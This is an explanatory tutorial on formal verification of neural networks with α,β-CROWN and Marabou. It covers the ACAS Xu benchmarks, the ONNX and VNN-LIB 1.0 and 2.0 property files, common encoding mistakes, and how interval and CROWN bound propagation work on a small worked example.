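# Running neural network verifiers: α,β-CROWN, Marabou and the practice around them

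## What question does a neural network verifier answer?

A neural network verifier is a program that takes a trained neural network and a claim about its behaviour, and tries either to prove that the claim holds for every input in a given region or to find an input there for which it fails. The field is young, and before *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified networks of 300 neurons each, dedicated tools had handled only very small ones, such as a network with a single layer of 10 to 20 hidden neurons.

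Most of the demand for neural network verifiers comes from engineers who want to use a network to control a physical system, such as an aircraft, a robot or a power grid. A network can work correctly on every input that has been tested and still fail on an untested one. α,β-CROWN and Marabou are two verifiers built for this problem. They use very different methods to answer the same kind of question.

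### The query

A query has three parts. The network is a function f that turns an input vector x into an output vector f(x). The input set X contains the allowed inputs and is usually a box, which means each coordinate of x has a lower and an upper limit. The property P is a condition on the outputs. The network has the property if f(x) satisfies P for every x in X.

A verifier comes at this from the other end and searches for an x in X for which f(x) violates P. Isac (2026), in *Verification of DNNs with Marabou*, a tutorial on the second of the two tools, writes the question as a formula: does an x exist for which φ(x) ∧ ¬ψ(N(x)) is true? Here φ describes the input set, N is the network and ψ is the property. If such an x exists, the query is satisfiable, the verdict is SAT, and x is a counterexample. If none exists, the verdict is UNSAT and the property holds. The words come from logic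 and they catch newcomers out, because UNSAT is the good news. (The files in which users write properties follow the same upside-down convention.)

Local robustness is the standard example. For an image that a classifier labels "cat", X is the set of all images that differ from it by at most ε in every pixel, and P requires the score for "cat" to stay above every other score. A counterexample is an image that looks almost the same but gets a different label.

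### A network small enough to check by hand

The following network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and two hidden neurons:

- z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂
- y = ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂)

ReLU (rectified linear unit) is the function max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The property to verify is that y stays below 2.5. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses the same two sums over the same square of inputs to illustrate a weakness of early verifiers.

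Each neuron is either on (z ≥ 0) or off (z ≤ 0), so there are four cases. Within each case, y is a linear function whose maximum is easy to find.

| z₁ | z₂ | y equals | Largest value of y | Reached at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 2x₁ | 2 | x₁ = 1, any x₂ |
| on | off | x₁ + x₂ | 2 | (1, 1) |
| off | on | x₁ − x₂ | 2 | (1, −1) |
| off | off | 0 | 0 | everywhere in this case |

The four cases cover the whole square, so the true maximum of y is 2. The property holds, so the correct verdict is UNSAT. If the property were y < 1.9, the input (1, 0) would be a counterexample, because both neurons equal 1 there and y equals 2.

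A program could skip the case analysis and bound each neuron separately. Both z₁ and z₂ range from −2 to 2, so each ReLU is at most 2 and y is at most 4. That bound is correct but too loose to prove a limit of 2.5. It is loose because z₁ reaches 2 only if x₂ is 1 and z₂ reaches 2 only if x₂ is −1, so they can't both be 2 at once. A program that stops here has neither a proof nor a counterexample, so it must answer "unknown".

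### Verdicts, soundness and completeness

"Unknown" means that the verifier stopped without reaching an answer. A timeout means that it was still running when the time ran out. Neither result gives any information about the network, so a timeout is not even weak evidence of safety. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, call a query together with its time limit an instance, and a set of related instances a benchmark.

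A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always reaches a definite verdict. Neither implies the other. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound but not complete, while one that tries a thousand random inputs and then reports UNSAT is complete but not sound. Most of the practical interest is in fast methods that are sound but incomplete. Wang and colleagues describe these methods as computing a guaranteed lower limit on a quantity that should be positive. A positive limit proves the property, but the property may still hold if the limit is negative. A complete verifier can use such a method as its inner step and keep dividing the problem until every part has an answer.

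A complete verifier is guaranteed to reach an answer only if it has enough time, and it may need more than any user can give it. If it times out, it is no more useful than an incomplete verifier.

The two definite verdicts also differ in how far a user has to trust the tool. Anyone can check a SAT verdict by running the network on the counterexample, but users have to trust an UNSAT verdict unless the tool also writes out a proof. When tools at VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, contradict each other, the rules put the burden of proof on the tool that claims a violation, because the organisers generally do not know the right answer. A tool may also be unsound even if its method is proved sound, because the proof assumes exact arithmetic. Katz and colleagues proved their method sound and complete, but implemented it in floating-point arithmetic for speed and said that their safeguards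 did not guarantee soundness.

### Why tests and attacks do not settle the question

Testing runs the network on finitely many inputs. Earlier certification work on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues judge this insufficient to rule out faulty behaviour, because the network's inputs are continuous and more inputs always lie between any two test points. They make the same criticism of an earlier verification method that replaced the region around an input with a finite grid, because its proofs hold only if the grid represents the region faithfully.

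An adversarial attack searches for a counterexample, typically by following the network's gradients towards a violation. If the attack succeeds, the query is SAT and the user doesn't need a verifier. If it fails, the user cannot tell whether no counterexample exists or the attack missed one. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, therefore distinguish attacks and tests, which cannot guarantee the absence of errors, from formal verification.

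In practice, verifiers combine the methods because finding a counterexample often takes much less computation than proving that none exists. In the 2025 competition, NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, first tried a fixed number of simulated inputs and began its proof only if it found no counterexample among them.

A proof covers only the set X and the property P that the user wrote down. A robustness proof for one photograph of a cat does not cover the next photograph, or establish that the first one shows a cat.

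### Why ReLU networks are hard

The hand proof needed four cases because each of two neurons could be on or off. If a neuron's input cannot change sign anywhere in X, the neuron is stable. It behaves like a linear function within X, so it adds no cases. An unstable neuron, whose input can take either sign, doubles the number of cases. Linear programming solves each case efficiently because only linear equations and inequalities remain, but n unstable neurons give up to 2ⁿ cases, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons.

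Katz and colleagues argued that no clever shortcut is likely to remove this growth altogether, because the problem is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every problem of that class in a time that grows only polynomially with its size, and a fast algorithm for one would give fast algorithms for all. Their argument translates 3-SAT, a standard hard problem from logic, into networks. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, and each clause demands that at least one of three true-or-false statements be true. Write true as 1 and false as 0. Then the expression

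1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

equals 1 if at least one of the three statements is true and 0 if all are false, and a single ReLU computes it. Build one such piece for each clause and add up the results. The sum reaches the number of clauses exactly when the inputs satisfy the whole formula. A verifier that answered every query quickly would therefore also solve every 3-SAT problem quickly.

The original 2017 proof had gaps in both halves, which Sälzer and Lange repaired. Network inputs are real numbers, so one half needs a way to exclude inputs such as 0.5, halfway between false and true. Katz and colleagues added a component that computes max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε), for a very small ε, and required the result to lie between 0 and ε. At x = 0.5 the result is 0, so the component fails to exclude it. The other half has to show that the problem is no harder than NP. Katz and colleagues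 proposed guessing a counterexample and running the network on it, but they didn't show that the guess fits into a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which neurons are on and which are off, then solve the remaining linear program.

The NP-hardness result still stands and has since been strengthened. The problem stays NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output, so depth is not what makes it hard. If the number of ReLU neurons stays below a fixed limit, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. Running time grows with the number of neurons not yet known to be active or inactive, and much of the engineering in α,β-CROWN and Marabou goes into reducing that number.

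Typical cases are also easier than the worst case. On the ACAS Xu networks, Katz and colleagues often found that explicitly fixing the states of about 10 per cent of the neurons determined the states of all the others.

### ACAS Xu

The same networks became the field's standard test case and were still among the VNN-COMP 2025 benchmarks. ACAS Xu tells an unmanned aircraft whether to hold its course or turn when another aircraft, the intruder, comes near. Its designers stored its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory use on certified avionics hardware. As a possible replacement, researchers trained 45 small networks that together need less than 3 megabytes.

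Each network has five inputs: the distance to the intruder, the angle to it, its heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. Six hidden layers contain 300 ReLU neurons in total. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advice (five values) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values).

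Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. In Property 3, X is the set of situations where the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians of straight ahead, and coming almost directly at the aircraft, with the aircraft flying at least 980 feet per second and the intruder at least 960. P is the condition that "clear of conflict" does not get the lowest score.

| Property | What it requires | Networks | Result in 2017 |
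|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 | 45 | UNSAT on 41, timeout on 4 |
| 2 | Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | SAT on 35, UNSAT on 1 |
| 3 | Intruder ahead and approaching: no "clear of conflict" | 42 | UNSAT on all |
| 4 | Intruder ahead, flying away but slower: no "clear of conflict" | 42 | UNSAT on all |
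| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | UNSAT |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | UNSAT |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timeout |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advice weak left: weak left or "clear of conflict" | 1 | SAT |
| 9 | Intruder nearby, previous advice weak right: strong left | 1 | UNSAT |
| 10 | Far-away intruder: "clear of conflict" | 1 | UNSAT |

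The two SAT rows had different consequences. Property 8 exposed a real disagreement between the network and the lookup table, which simulations had also shown, and the remedy was to retrain the network. Property 2 failed on 35 of 36 networks, but the property was judged too strict and the networks fine, because they have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away.

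The 41 successful proofs of property 1 took about four and a half days of computing in total. Proof time also depends heavily on the size of the input set. In a separate series of robustness queries on one of the networks, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove robustness around one input for perturbations of up to 0.01, and about four hours for perturbations of up to 0.1.

### The two tools

α,β-CROWN comes from machine learning. It computes guaranteed limits on a network's outputs by passing linear bounds through the layers, a technique called bound propagation, and if the limits are too loose it splits the query into smaller ones and tries again, which is known as branch-and-bound. Graphics processors suit this work well: Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, speak of tens of thousands of subproblems at the same time. CROWN is the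 name of an early bound-propagation method, and α and β are two sets of adjustable parameters that later papers added to tighten its bounds. The team behind the 2021 version came from Carnegie Mellon, Northeastern, Columbia and UCLA. Huan Zhang, one of its members, now leads the development at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. According to the team's own slides for Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, in *Clip-and-Verify*, the tool won VNN-COMP every year from 2021 to 2025.

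Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, comes from formal methods, the part of computer science that proves things about hardware and software. It turns the network and the negated property into one large system of linear equations, bounds and ReLU constraints, and looks for values that satisfy all of them. Any such values contain a counterexample, and if Marabou can show that none exist, the property holds. Guy Katz, now at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, and Clark Barrett at Stanford have been involved since Reluplex. *Marabou 2.0*, by Wu, Isac and colleagues, also has contributors from Heriot-Watt, Strathclyde, East China Normal University and the company NRI Secure. The project's page at Assured Autonomy lists the US defence research agency DARPA, the Federal Aviation Administration, Ford, Intel, Siemens and General Electric among its funders.

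Users apply both tools well beyond image robustness. Li and colleagues apply α,β-CROWN to control systems, where the "network" in the query is a chain of several functions. To show that a controller brings a system to rest, for example, they use a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the resting point and positive elsewhere. X is a box of states, f computes V at the next state minus V at the present one, and P is the condition that this difference stays below a tiny tolerance. They use much the same method for barrier functions, which certify that a system stays out of unsafe states. They also use the bounds directly to enclose all the states a system can reach in one step.

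Isac's examples of uses for Marabou include robot controllers, congestion control in computer networks, a wildfire detector, and explanations that come with a formal guarantee. In one of the robot studies, Marabou was used to check whether the robot could return to an earlier state within a fixed number of steps, and so drive in a circle forever, and it found such loops.

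## How are a network and its property written down for a verifier?

A verifier reads two files, one containing the network in ONNX format and the other containing the input set and the property in the VNN-LIB language. It checks exactly the query in those files, so a mistake in either one produces a result that is correct for a different query from the one the user intended.

### The network file

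ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) is an open format for trained models that lets developers train a network in one framework, such as PyTorch, and run it in another. An ONNX file stores the network's weights and a graph of operators. Each operator takes in tensors, which are arrays of numbers with any number of dimensions, and produces new ones.

The two-neuron network, y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), needs a matrix multiplication to compute the two sums, a ReLU, and another multiplication to add the results. These lines of Python build it in PyTorch and export it:

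```
import torch
net = torch.nn.Sequential(
    torch.nn.Linear(2, 2, bias=False),
    torch.nn.ReLU(),
    torch.nn.Linear(2, 1, bias=False))
net[0].weight.data = torch.tensor([[1., 1.], [1., -1.]])
net[2].weight.data = torch.tensor([[1., 1.]])
torch.onnx.export(net, torch.zeros(1, 2), "tiny.onnx")
```

The call to `torch.zeros(1, 2)` supplies a sample input, from which the exporter learns the input's shape: one example with two numbers.

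ONNX has many more operators than verifiers can handle. Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet*, therefore limited version 1.0 of the VNN-LIB standard to 21 of them, including convolution, pooling, ReLU, sigmoid and softmax. They left out recurrent networks and residual networks, in which some connections skip layers. VNN-COMP's CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks nevertheless use residual networks. In practice, the tool determines what a user can verify. Bright, a verifier from the University of Kent, supports only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU, while α,β-CROWN also accepts transformers and trigonometric functions.

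### The property file, line by line

VNN-LIB takes its syntax from SMT-LIB, a common language for automated reasoning programs. The operator comes first, so x ≤ 1 becomes `(<= x 1)`. This is the complete VNN-LIB 1.0 file for the claim that y stays below 2.5:

```
; Can the output reach 2.5?
(declare-const X_0 Real)
(declare-const X_1 Real)
(declare-const Y_0 Real)

(assert (>= X_0 -1.0))
(assert (<= X_0 1.0))
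(assert (>= X_1 -1.0))
(assert (<= X_1 1.0))

(assert (>= Y_0 2.5))
```

The semicolon starts a comment. The three `declare-const` lines introduce the variables, with X names for the network's inputs and Y names for its outputs. Numbering starts at zero, so `X_0` is x₁ and `X_1` is x₂. The next four lines describe the input set, the square from −1 to 1 in both directions.

The last line asserts that y is at least 2.5, the opposite of what the user wants to prove, because the file describes a counterexample. All assertions must hold at once, so a solution is an input inside the square that breaks the property. No such input exists, because y never exceeds 2, so the verifier returns UNSAT, which means the property is proved.

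The property file does not name the network. The user passes the ONNX file to the tool separately, so one property file can be used with many networks, as the ACAS Xu files are.

VNN-LIB 1.0 never had a formal grammar, so no definitive rules settle details such as the declarations. In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) describe 1.0 queries as containing only assertions and report that developers had implemented incompatible variants of the language.

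Even the rule that the file describes counterexamples is a convention of the competition. Demarchi and colleagues use a cruise-control network whose output is an acceleration that should stay in the range −3 ≤ y ≤ 1. If a user copied those limits into a competition file, the verifier would search for an input that produces an acceptable acceleration, and it would return SAT for almost any network. The correct assertion is `(or (< Y_0 -3.0) (> Y_0 1.0))`. The sentence that explains their formula gives the range as −1 to 3, which shows how easy it is to get the signs wrong.

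### Image robustness

Suppose a classifier has three outputs, `Y_0` for cat, `Y_1` for dog and `Y_2` for fox, and the photograph shows a cat. If the first pixel has brightness 0.40 and ε is 0.01, the file requires `X_0` to lie between 0.39 and 0.41, and does the same for every other pixel. The property fails as soon as dog or fox catches up with cat, so the counterexample is a disjunction:

```
(assert (or (>= Y_1 Y_0)
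            (>= Y_2 Y_0)))
```

Writing two separate assertions instead would make the query much weaker, because a counterexample would then need both dog and fox to score at least as high as cat. An image with scores of 2 for cat, 3 for dog and 1 for fox is misclassified, but it would not count as a counterexample. The verifier could therefore report UNSAT even when such images exist.

A CIFAR-100 image has 3,072 input values and 100 classes, so the file has 6,144 input bounds and 99 alternatives in the disjunction. Users therefore generate such files with a script.

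Negation can also turn an "or" into an "and". In the Yolo benchmark, which the α,β-CROWN team built from an object detector, the property holds if at least one bounding box still finds the object, so a counterexample has to make every box fail.

### Mistakes that change the query

A verifier cannot detect most encoding mistakes, because the faulty file is still a valid query.

A reversed output inequality is most dangerous when the network violates the property on every input, because the verifier then returns UNSAT, which looks like a proof. In the two-neuron example, y is always below 3. To test the false claim that y is always at least 3, the correct file asserts `(< Y_0 3.0)` and gives SAT. A user who asserts the claim itself, `(>= Y_0 3.0)`, gets UNSAT and reads it as a proof. Reversed input limits can also produce false proofs. If `X_0` has to be at least 1 and at most −1, the input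 set is empty, so every property of every network is reported as proved.

The choice between ≥ and > matters at the boundary. In exact arithmetic, the two-neuron network's output reaches 2 at (1, 0) but never exceeds it, so `(>= Y_0 2.0)` is SAT and `(> Y_0 2.0)` is UNSAT. Some parsers do not accept strict inequalities. Agate, a new verifier by David Shriver, did not accept them when he submitted it to the 2026 competition. Users of such a tool can instead prove a slightly weaker limit, for example by showing that `(>= Y_0 2.001)` is UNSAT.

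Many image pipelines normalise the input outside the network, subtracting a mean from each pixel and dividing by a standard deviation. If the ONNX file does not include this step, the input limits in the VNN-LIB file must be in normalised units. With a standard deviation of 0.25, a perturbation of 1/255 becomes 4/255. A user who forgets the conversion and writes 1/255 proves robustness only against changes a quarter of the intended size. Building the normalisation into the ONNX file as a first layer avoids this problem. The layer is linear, so it adds little work for the verifier.

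Flattening is the step that turns a multidimensional image into the single list `X_0`, `X_1`, `X_2` and so on. Demarchi and colleagues allow either a flat number or one index per dimension, and recommend the latter. They describe the flat numbering as row-major, which means that the last index changes fastest. Their formula, however, is

k = i₁ + d₁i₂ + d₁d₂i₃ + …

where the i's are the indices, counted from zero, and the d's are the sizes of the dimensions. Here the first index changes fastest, which is column-major order. For an array with 2 rows and 3 columns, the element in the first row and second column gets number 1 in row-major order but number 2 from the formula. A script that uses the wrong order puts the limits around a scrambled image.

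A softmax layer turns a classifier's raw scores into probabilities without changing their order. Removing it therefore doesn't change the meaning of a robustness query, and the verifier has one less nonlinear function to handle. Removing it does change the meaning of a property with a fixed threshold, such as "the cat output stays above 0.9", because the threshold then applies to a raw score instead of a probability.

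A tool usually reports an error when it doesn't support an operator, but the user may then silently change what is being verified by editing the network to fix the error. In the NN4Sys benchmark, one of the original applications was a database index made of several small networks, where the first network chose which of the others to run. Verifiers could not conveniently handle this selection step, so the proposers trained one larger network to replace them all. They describe the change openly, but a proof about the replacement does not cover the original index.

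ONNX versions can also change what an operator does. Version 13 of the operator set, for example, changed softmax's default dimension. Roy and colleagues point out that users should record both the ONNX and VNN-LIB versions of a verification task, and that users sometimes omit them.

A few cheap checks catch most of these errors:

- Run some inputs through the original model, with all its preprocessing, and through the exported file in ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running ONNX models. The outputs should agree up to rounding.
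- Delete the output assertion. The remaining query must be SAT, because otherwise the input set is empty.
- Move the threshold until an input with a known output violates the property. The verdict must be SAT.
- Feed every counterexample back into the original pipeline.

### How users worked around version 1.0

VNN-LIB 1.0 assumes one network with one input tensor and one output tensor. When a property did not fit this format, users moved part of it into the network.

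LinearizeNN, a benchmark from Stony Brook University, is about a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. The network has four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers between −0.8 and 0.8 that stand for changes in the surroundings. The proposers had approximated the controller with a set of linear models and wanted to check that its output always stays close to them. As Kaulen and colleagues record, the query for each linear model has the form

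Ax + b + L ≤ f(x) ≤ Ax + b + U

where L and U are the permitted errors. The input x appears on both sides of the output, which the proposers could not express in VNN-LIB. They added a skip connection that carries the inputs through to the end of the network, and then a linear layer that combines them with the output. After that, ordinary limits on the new outputs were enough.

In the small example, a user can check that y stays below x₁ + 1.5 in the same way, by adding a layer that computes y − x₁ and asserting that the result is at least 1.5.

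The language itself may not have been the obstacle. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists linear arithmetic among the things that version 1.0 could not express, but Roy and colleagues write that version 2.0 has the same arithmetic operations as 1.0. Without a formal grammar, the tools' parsers determined what could be expressed.

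The ml4acopf benchmark, from the Georgia Institute of Technology and Los Alamos National Laboratory, builds part of the property into the network. The original network predicts how to run a power grid at the lowest cost, and the property is that the prediction does not violate the grid's physical and technical limits by more than a tolerance. These limits concern the power balance at each node, the flow through each line, the output of each generator and the voltages. Computing the violations requires squares, sines and cosines, but VNN-LIB has no trigonometric functions, so the benchmark adds a second component to the network that calculates the violations. The prediction network contains only matrix multiplications and ReLUs, but with the added component a verifier also has to bound sigmoid, quadratic and trigonometric functions.

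Properties that compare two runs of a network need a similar trick. Monotonicity, for example, requires a larger input to give a larger output. To check such properties, users had to merge two copies of the network into one ONNX file. Roy and colleagues object that the verifier cannot reuse the bounds for one copy on the other, and that the file it verifies is no longer the file that runs in the product.

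### VNN-LIB 2.0

Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced the new version in December 2025, and the paper by Roy and colleagues, of which he is an author, followed in May 2026. A 2.0 file has an opening line with the version number, then one or more network declarations, then the assertions. Without the version line, the two-neuron query looks like this:

```
(declare-network f
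  (declare-input X float32 [1,2])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1,1]))

(assert (>= X[0,0] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[0,0] 1.0))
(assert (>= X[0,1] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[0,1] 1.0))
(assert (>= Y[0,0] 2.5))
```

The file still describes a counterexample, but each tensor now has a type, here 32-bit floating-point numbers, and a shape. Every reference to an element must give one index per dimension, so flattening order no longer matters. A type checker rejects an index outside the shape, a model whose shape differs from the declaration, and a comparison between numbers of different types. It cannot detect a reversed inequality, missing normalisation, or swapped height and width in a square image.

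The names X and Y are arbitrary. The tool matches the declared inputs and outputs to those of the ONNX model by order, so users don't have to rewrite a query when a new export renames parts of the model. However, if two inputs of the same type and shape are swapped, the mistake can go undetected.

A declaration may contain several inputs and outputs, such as an image together with its metadata. It may also name a hidden tensor, so that a query can constrain values in the middle of the network. The user must then identify the tensor by its name in the ONNX file, so the query breaks if a new export changes that name.

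A query may also declare several networks. The following one asks whether the two-neuron network is monotonic in x₁:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [1,2])
  (declare-output Y real [1,1]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input U real [1,2])
  (declare-output V real [1,1]))

(assert (<= X[0,0] U[0,0]))
(assert (== X[0,1] U[0,1]))
(assert (> Y[0,0] V[0,0]))
```

A counterexample would be two inputs with the same x₂, where the one with the smaller or equal x₁ gives the larger output. None exists, even if the inputs are unbounded, because neither ReLU's output can fall when x₁ rises. The `equal-to` line means that both declarations refer to the same model file, so the verifier can transfer bounds from one to the other. The keyword `isomorphic-to` is for two networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining.

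| Need | Workaround in 1.0 | In 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs in one inequality | Skip connection (LinearizeNN) | Write the inequality directly |
| Two runs of one network | Merge two copies into one file | `equal-to` |
| Constraint on a hidden layer | Alter the network to expose it | `declare-hidden` |
| Sines and cosines | Compute them in the network (ml4acopf) | No change |

The last row stays because the 2.0 grammar has only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The ml4acopf proposers could move the squares into the property file, but not the trigonometric functions.

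### What a 2.0 query means

Roy and colleagues included the type `real`, used in the monotonicity query, so that the standard would not exclude verifiers that treat a network as a function on exact real numbers. Many verifiers do this, although the deployed network rounds its results. A user who declares every tensor as `real` permits the verifier to ignore rounding and accepts that the proof may not hold for the running program. With `float32`, the query is about the floating-point computation itself.

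Defining that computation is difficult because part of a query's meaning is in the ONNX file, and ONNX keeps changing and has no formal semantics. No document defines mathematically what each operator computes. A working group formed in 2024 to write such a definition for a subset of ONNX, but by 2026 it had not announced a release date.

The answer that Roy and colleagues give is what they call a network theory. It is a list of everything that VNN-LIB needs to know about a model format: its number types, its tensors, how to refer to the output of a node, when two models have the same structure, and which function a model computes. They define VNN-LIB in terms of this list, whatever the entries turn out to be. Each version of the ONNX operator set supplies its own entries, and the verifier reads the version from the model file. A query with declarations N and assertions A, applied to models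 M, then means:

∃X such that every assertion in A is true under Δ(N, M, X)

X is a choice of input tensors, and Δ assigns every declared name the value it takes when the models run on X. To interpret a `real` query, one replaces only the function the model computes with its exact real-number version.

This makes VNN-LIB itself precise, but a `float32` query still has no complete mathematical definition until someone does the difficult part, which is writing the entries for an actual ONNX version.

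The team also wrote the whole definition in Agda, a proof assistant that checks definitions and proofs by machine. This rules out inconsistencies between the syntax and its meaning that are hard to spot on paper. Developers can use this fixed definition to prove their tools correct, though it does not itself show that any verifier is correct.

### Moving to 2.0

Daggitt lists three steps for verifier developers: add one of the ready-made parsing libraries, adapt the code that traverses the property, and support a new standard command line. Libraries exist for C++, Python, Julia and Agda. By his team's own measurements, the parsers are 2 to 1,000 times faster than those in some existing verifiers.

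The command line includes a way for a verifier to report which features it supports. For example, a tool may report that it accepts only queries with a single network. Developers can therefore adopt the new syntax without supporting every new feature at once.

Python users can install the parser with `pip install vnnlib`. The package's version numbers differ from those of the format it reads. According to VNN-LIB's package page, releases numbered 1.0 read VNN-LIB 2.0, and release 0.0.1 reads VNN-LIB 1.0. The package can also convert a query into the format that earlier competitions used, which helps developers who want to leave the rest of their tool unchanged.

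Converting old files is mostly mechanical. Users replace the variable declarations with a network declaration, and `X_0` with an indexed name. They also have to remove any `and` or `or` with a single argument, because the new grammar requires at least two.

The 2026 competition was the first large test of version 2.0. All 24 benchmarks in its regular track came in both versions, and four in the extended track came only in 2.0. Two of those four are variants of ACAS Xu, with names that refer to monotonicity and isomorphic networks. Ladner and colleagues describe adoption as wide. They report that tools could handle most of the 2.0 files and fell back on version 1.0 when a file contained an unknown construct. They do not report how many results came from each version, so it is hard to tell how complete the support was.

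The four benchmarks without a 1.0 version are better evidence of support, because tools could not fall back on the older format. α,β-CROWN had the top score on all four. Its team keeps the competition submission separate from the main version and directs users to the main version, so it is worth testing that version before relying on the new features. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, also gained support for multiple inputs and networks. SobolBox, a tool that searches for counterexamples, still accepted only 1.0 files. Marabou did not take part, so the competition provides no evidence about its support.

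The 2026 competition still included LinearizeNN and ml4acopf with their workarounds, although LinearizeNN no longer needs its skip connection. The organisers intend to move entirely to version 2.0 in 2027 and use its standard command line.

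## How does bound propagation work, and which of its settings matter?

α,β-CROWN runs bound propagation, its method for computing guaranteed limits on a network's outputs, on the whole query and then on every smaller query that it creates by splitting. The speed and tightness of this step therefore largely determine what the tool can prove.

The two-neuron network y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1, is small enough to bound by hand with each of the main versions of bound propagation. The true range of y is 0 to 2, and the property to prove is again that y stays below 2.5.

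### Interval propagation

Interval bound propagation, or IBP, keeps one lower and one upper limit for every number in the network and passes them forward layer by layer. For a layer that computes Wh + b, where h has limits l and u, the new limits are

l′ = W⁺l + W⁻u + b
u′ = W⁺u + W⁻l + b

W⁺ contains the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. A ReLU then turns the bounds l and u into max(0, l) and max(0, u).

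Interval bound propagation is the neuron-by-neuron calculation that gave y ≤ 4 in the example. It takes only about as much computation as running the network twice, but it doesn't track how the numbers depend on each other. If x lies between −1 and 1, it bounds x − x between −2 and 2, even though x − x is always 0.

### CROWN

CROWN keeps track of these connections by bounding the output with a linear function of the input. Weighted sums are already linear, and so are stable neurons. For an unstable neuron with limits l < 0 < u, CROWN encloses the ReLU between two straight lines:

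αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with 0 ≤ α ≤ 1

The upper line connects the two ends of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). The lower line passes through the origin with slope α. In the example l is −2 and u is 2, so the upper line is z/2 + 1 for both neurons. Substituting it gives

y ≤ (z₁/2 + 1) + (z₂/2 + 1) = (z₁ + z₂)/2 + 2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

The two x₂ terms cancel, so the limit falls from 4 to 3. That is still too high to prove the property, because the upper line overestimates the neurons. At the input (1, 0), for instance, both neurons equal 1, but the line gives 1.5 for each.

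Users can get such a bound from α,β-CROWN directly. In the Python interface that Li and colleagues describe, setting the maximum number of iterations to 1 turns off splitting and returns the plain CROWN bound. With `net` as the PyTorch version of the example, the code is:

```
from abcrown import (ABCrownSolver, ConfigBuilder,
    IOConstraints, input_vars, output_vars)
x, y = input_vars(2), output_vars(1)
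cfg = ConfigBuilder.from_defaults().set("bab/max_iterations", 1)
solver = ABCrownSolver(net, x, y, config=cfg)
box = IOConstraints(input_vars=x,
    input_constraints=(x >= [-1., -1.]) & (x <= [1., 1.]))
result = solver.compute_bounds(constraints=box, objective=y,
    return_linear_bounds=True)
print(result.upper, result.linear_bounds)
```

The upper limit should be 3, by the calculation above. The last argument makes the tool also return the linear function, which here is x₁ + 2.

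### Deep networks and their hidden limits

For a deep network, the verifier works backwards from the output. It first rewrites the property as f(x) > 0, so y < 2.5 becomes f = 2.5 − y, and looks for a lower limit on f. Suppose it has already reached some hidden layer and has a bound of the form f(x) ≥ a·ReLU(z) + d, where a is a row of coefficients. It then does the following:

1. It replaces each ReLU that has a positive coefficient by its lower line, and each ReLU that has a negative coefficient by its upper line. The choice depends on the sign because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it.
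2. It replaces z by Wh + b, where h is the output of the layer before, and multiplies out. This gives a new row of coefficients, for h.
3. It repeats both steps until only the input x is left.

The result is a linear function of x, which is minimized over a box by setting inputs with positive coefficients to their lower limits and the others to their upper limits. In the example, this gives f ≥ 0.5 − x₁ ≥ −0.5. This lower bound is negative, so the verdict is "unknown".

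The lines in step 1 depend on l and u, so the verifier needs limits on every hidden neuron before it can bound the output. If the input set is a box, interval arithmetic gives exact limits for the first layer. For later layers, the simplest and tightest method that Li and colleagues describe is to treat each neuron as the output of a smaller network and run the whole backward procedure on it.

These hidden limits have a large effect on the final bound. At z = 0 the upper line lies above the ReLU by −ul/(u − l), so halving both limits halves the error there. Tighter limits can also show that a neuron is stable, which removes its error. For instance, if the example network had one more neuron on top, v = ReLU(y − 3.5), v would always be 0 because y never exceeds 2.

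| Limits on y − 3.5 computed by | Final bound computed by | Upper limit on y − 3.5 | Upper limit on v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | Intervals | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Intervals | Backward substitution | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Backward substitution | Backward substitution | −0.5 | 0 |

Only the last row gives the exact answer, because only there does the verifier know that the new neuron is off.

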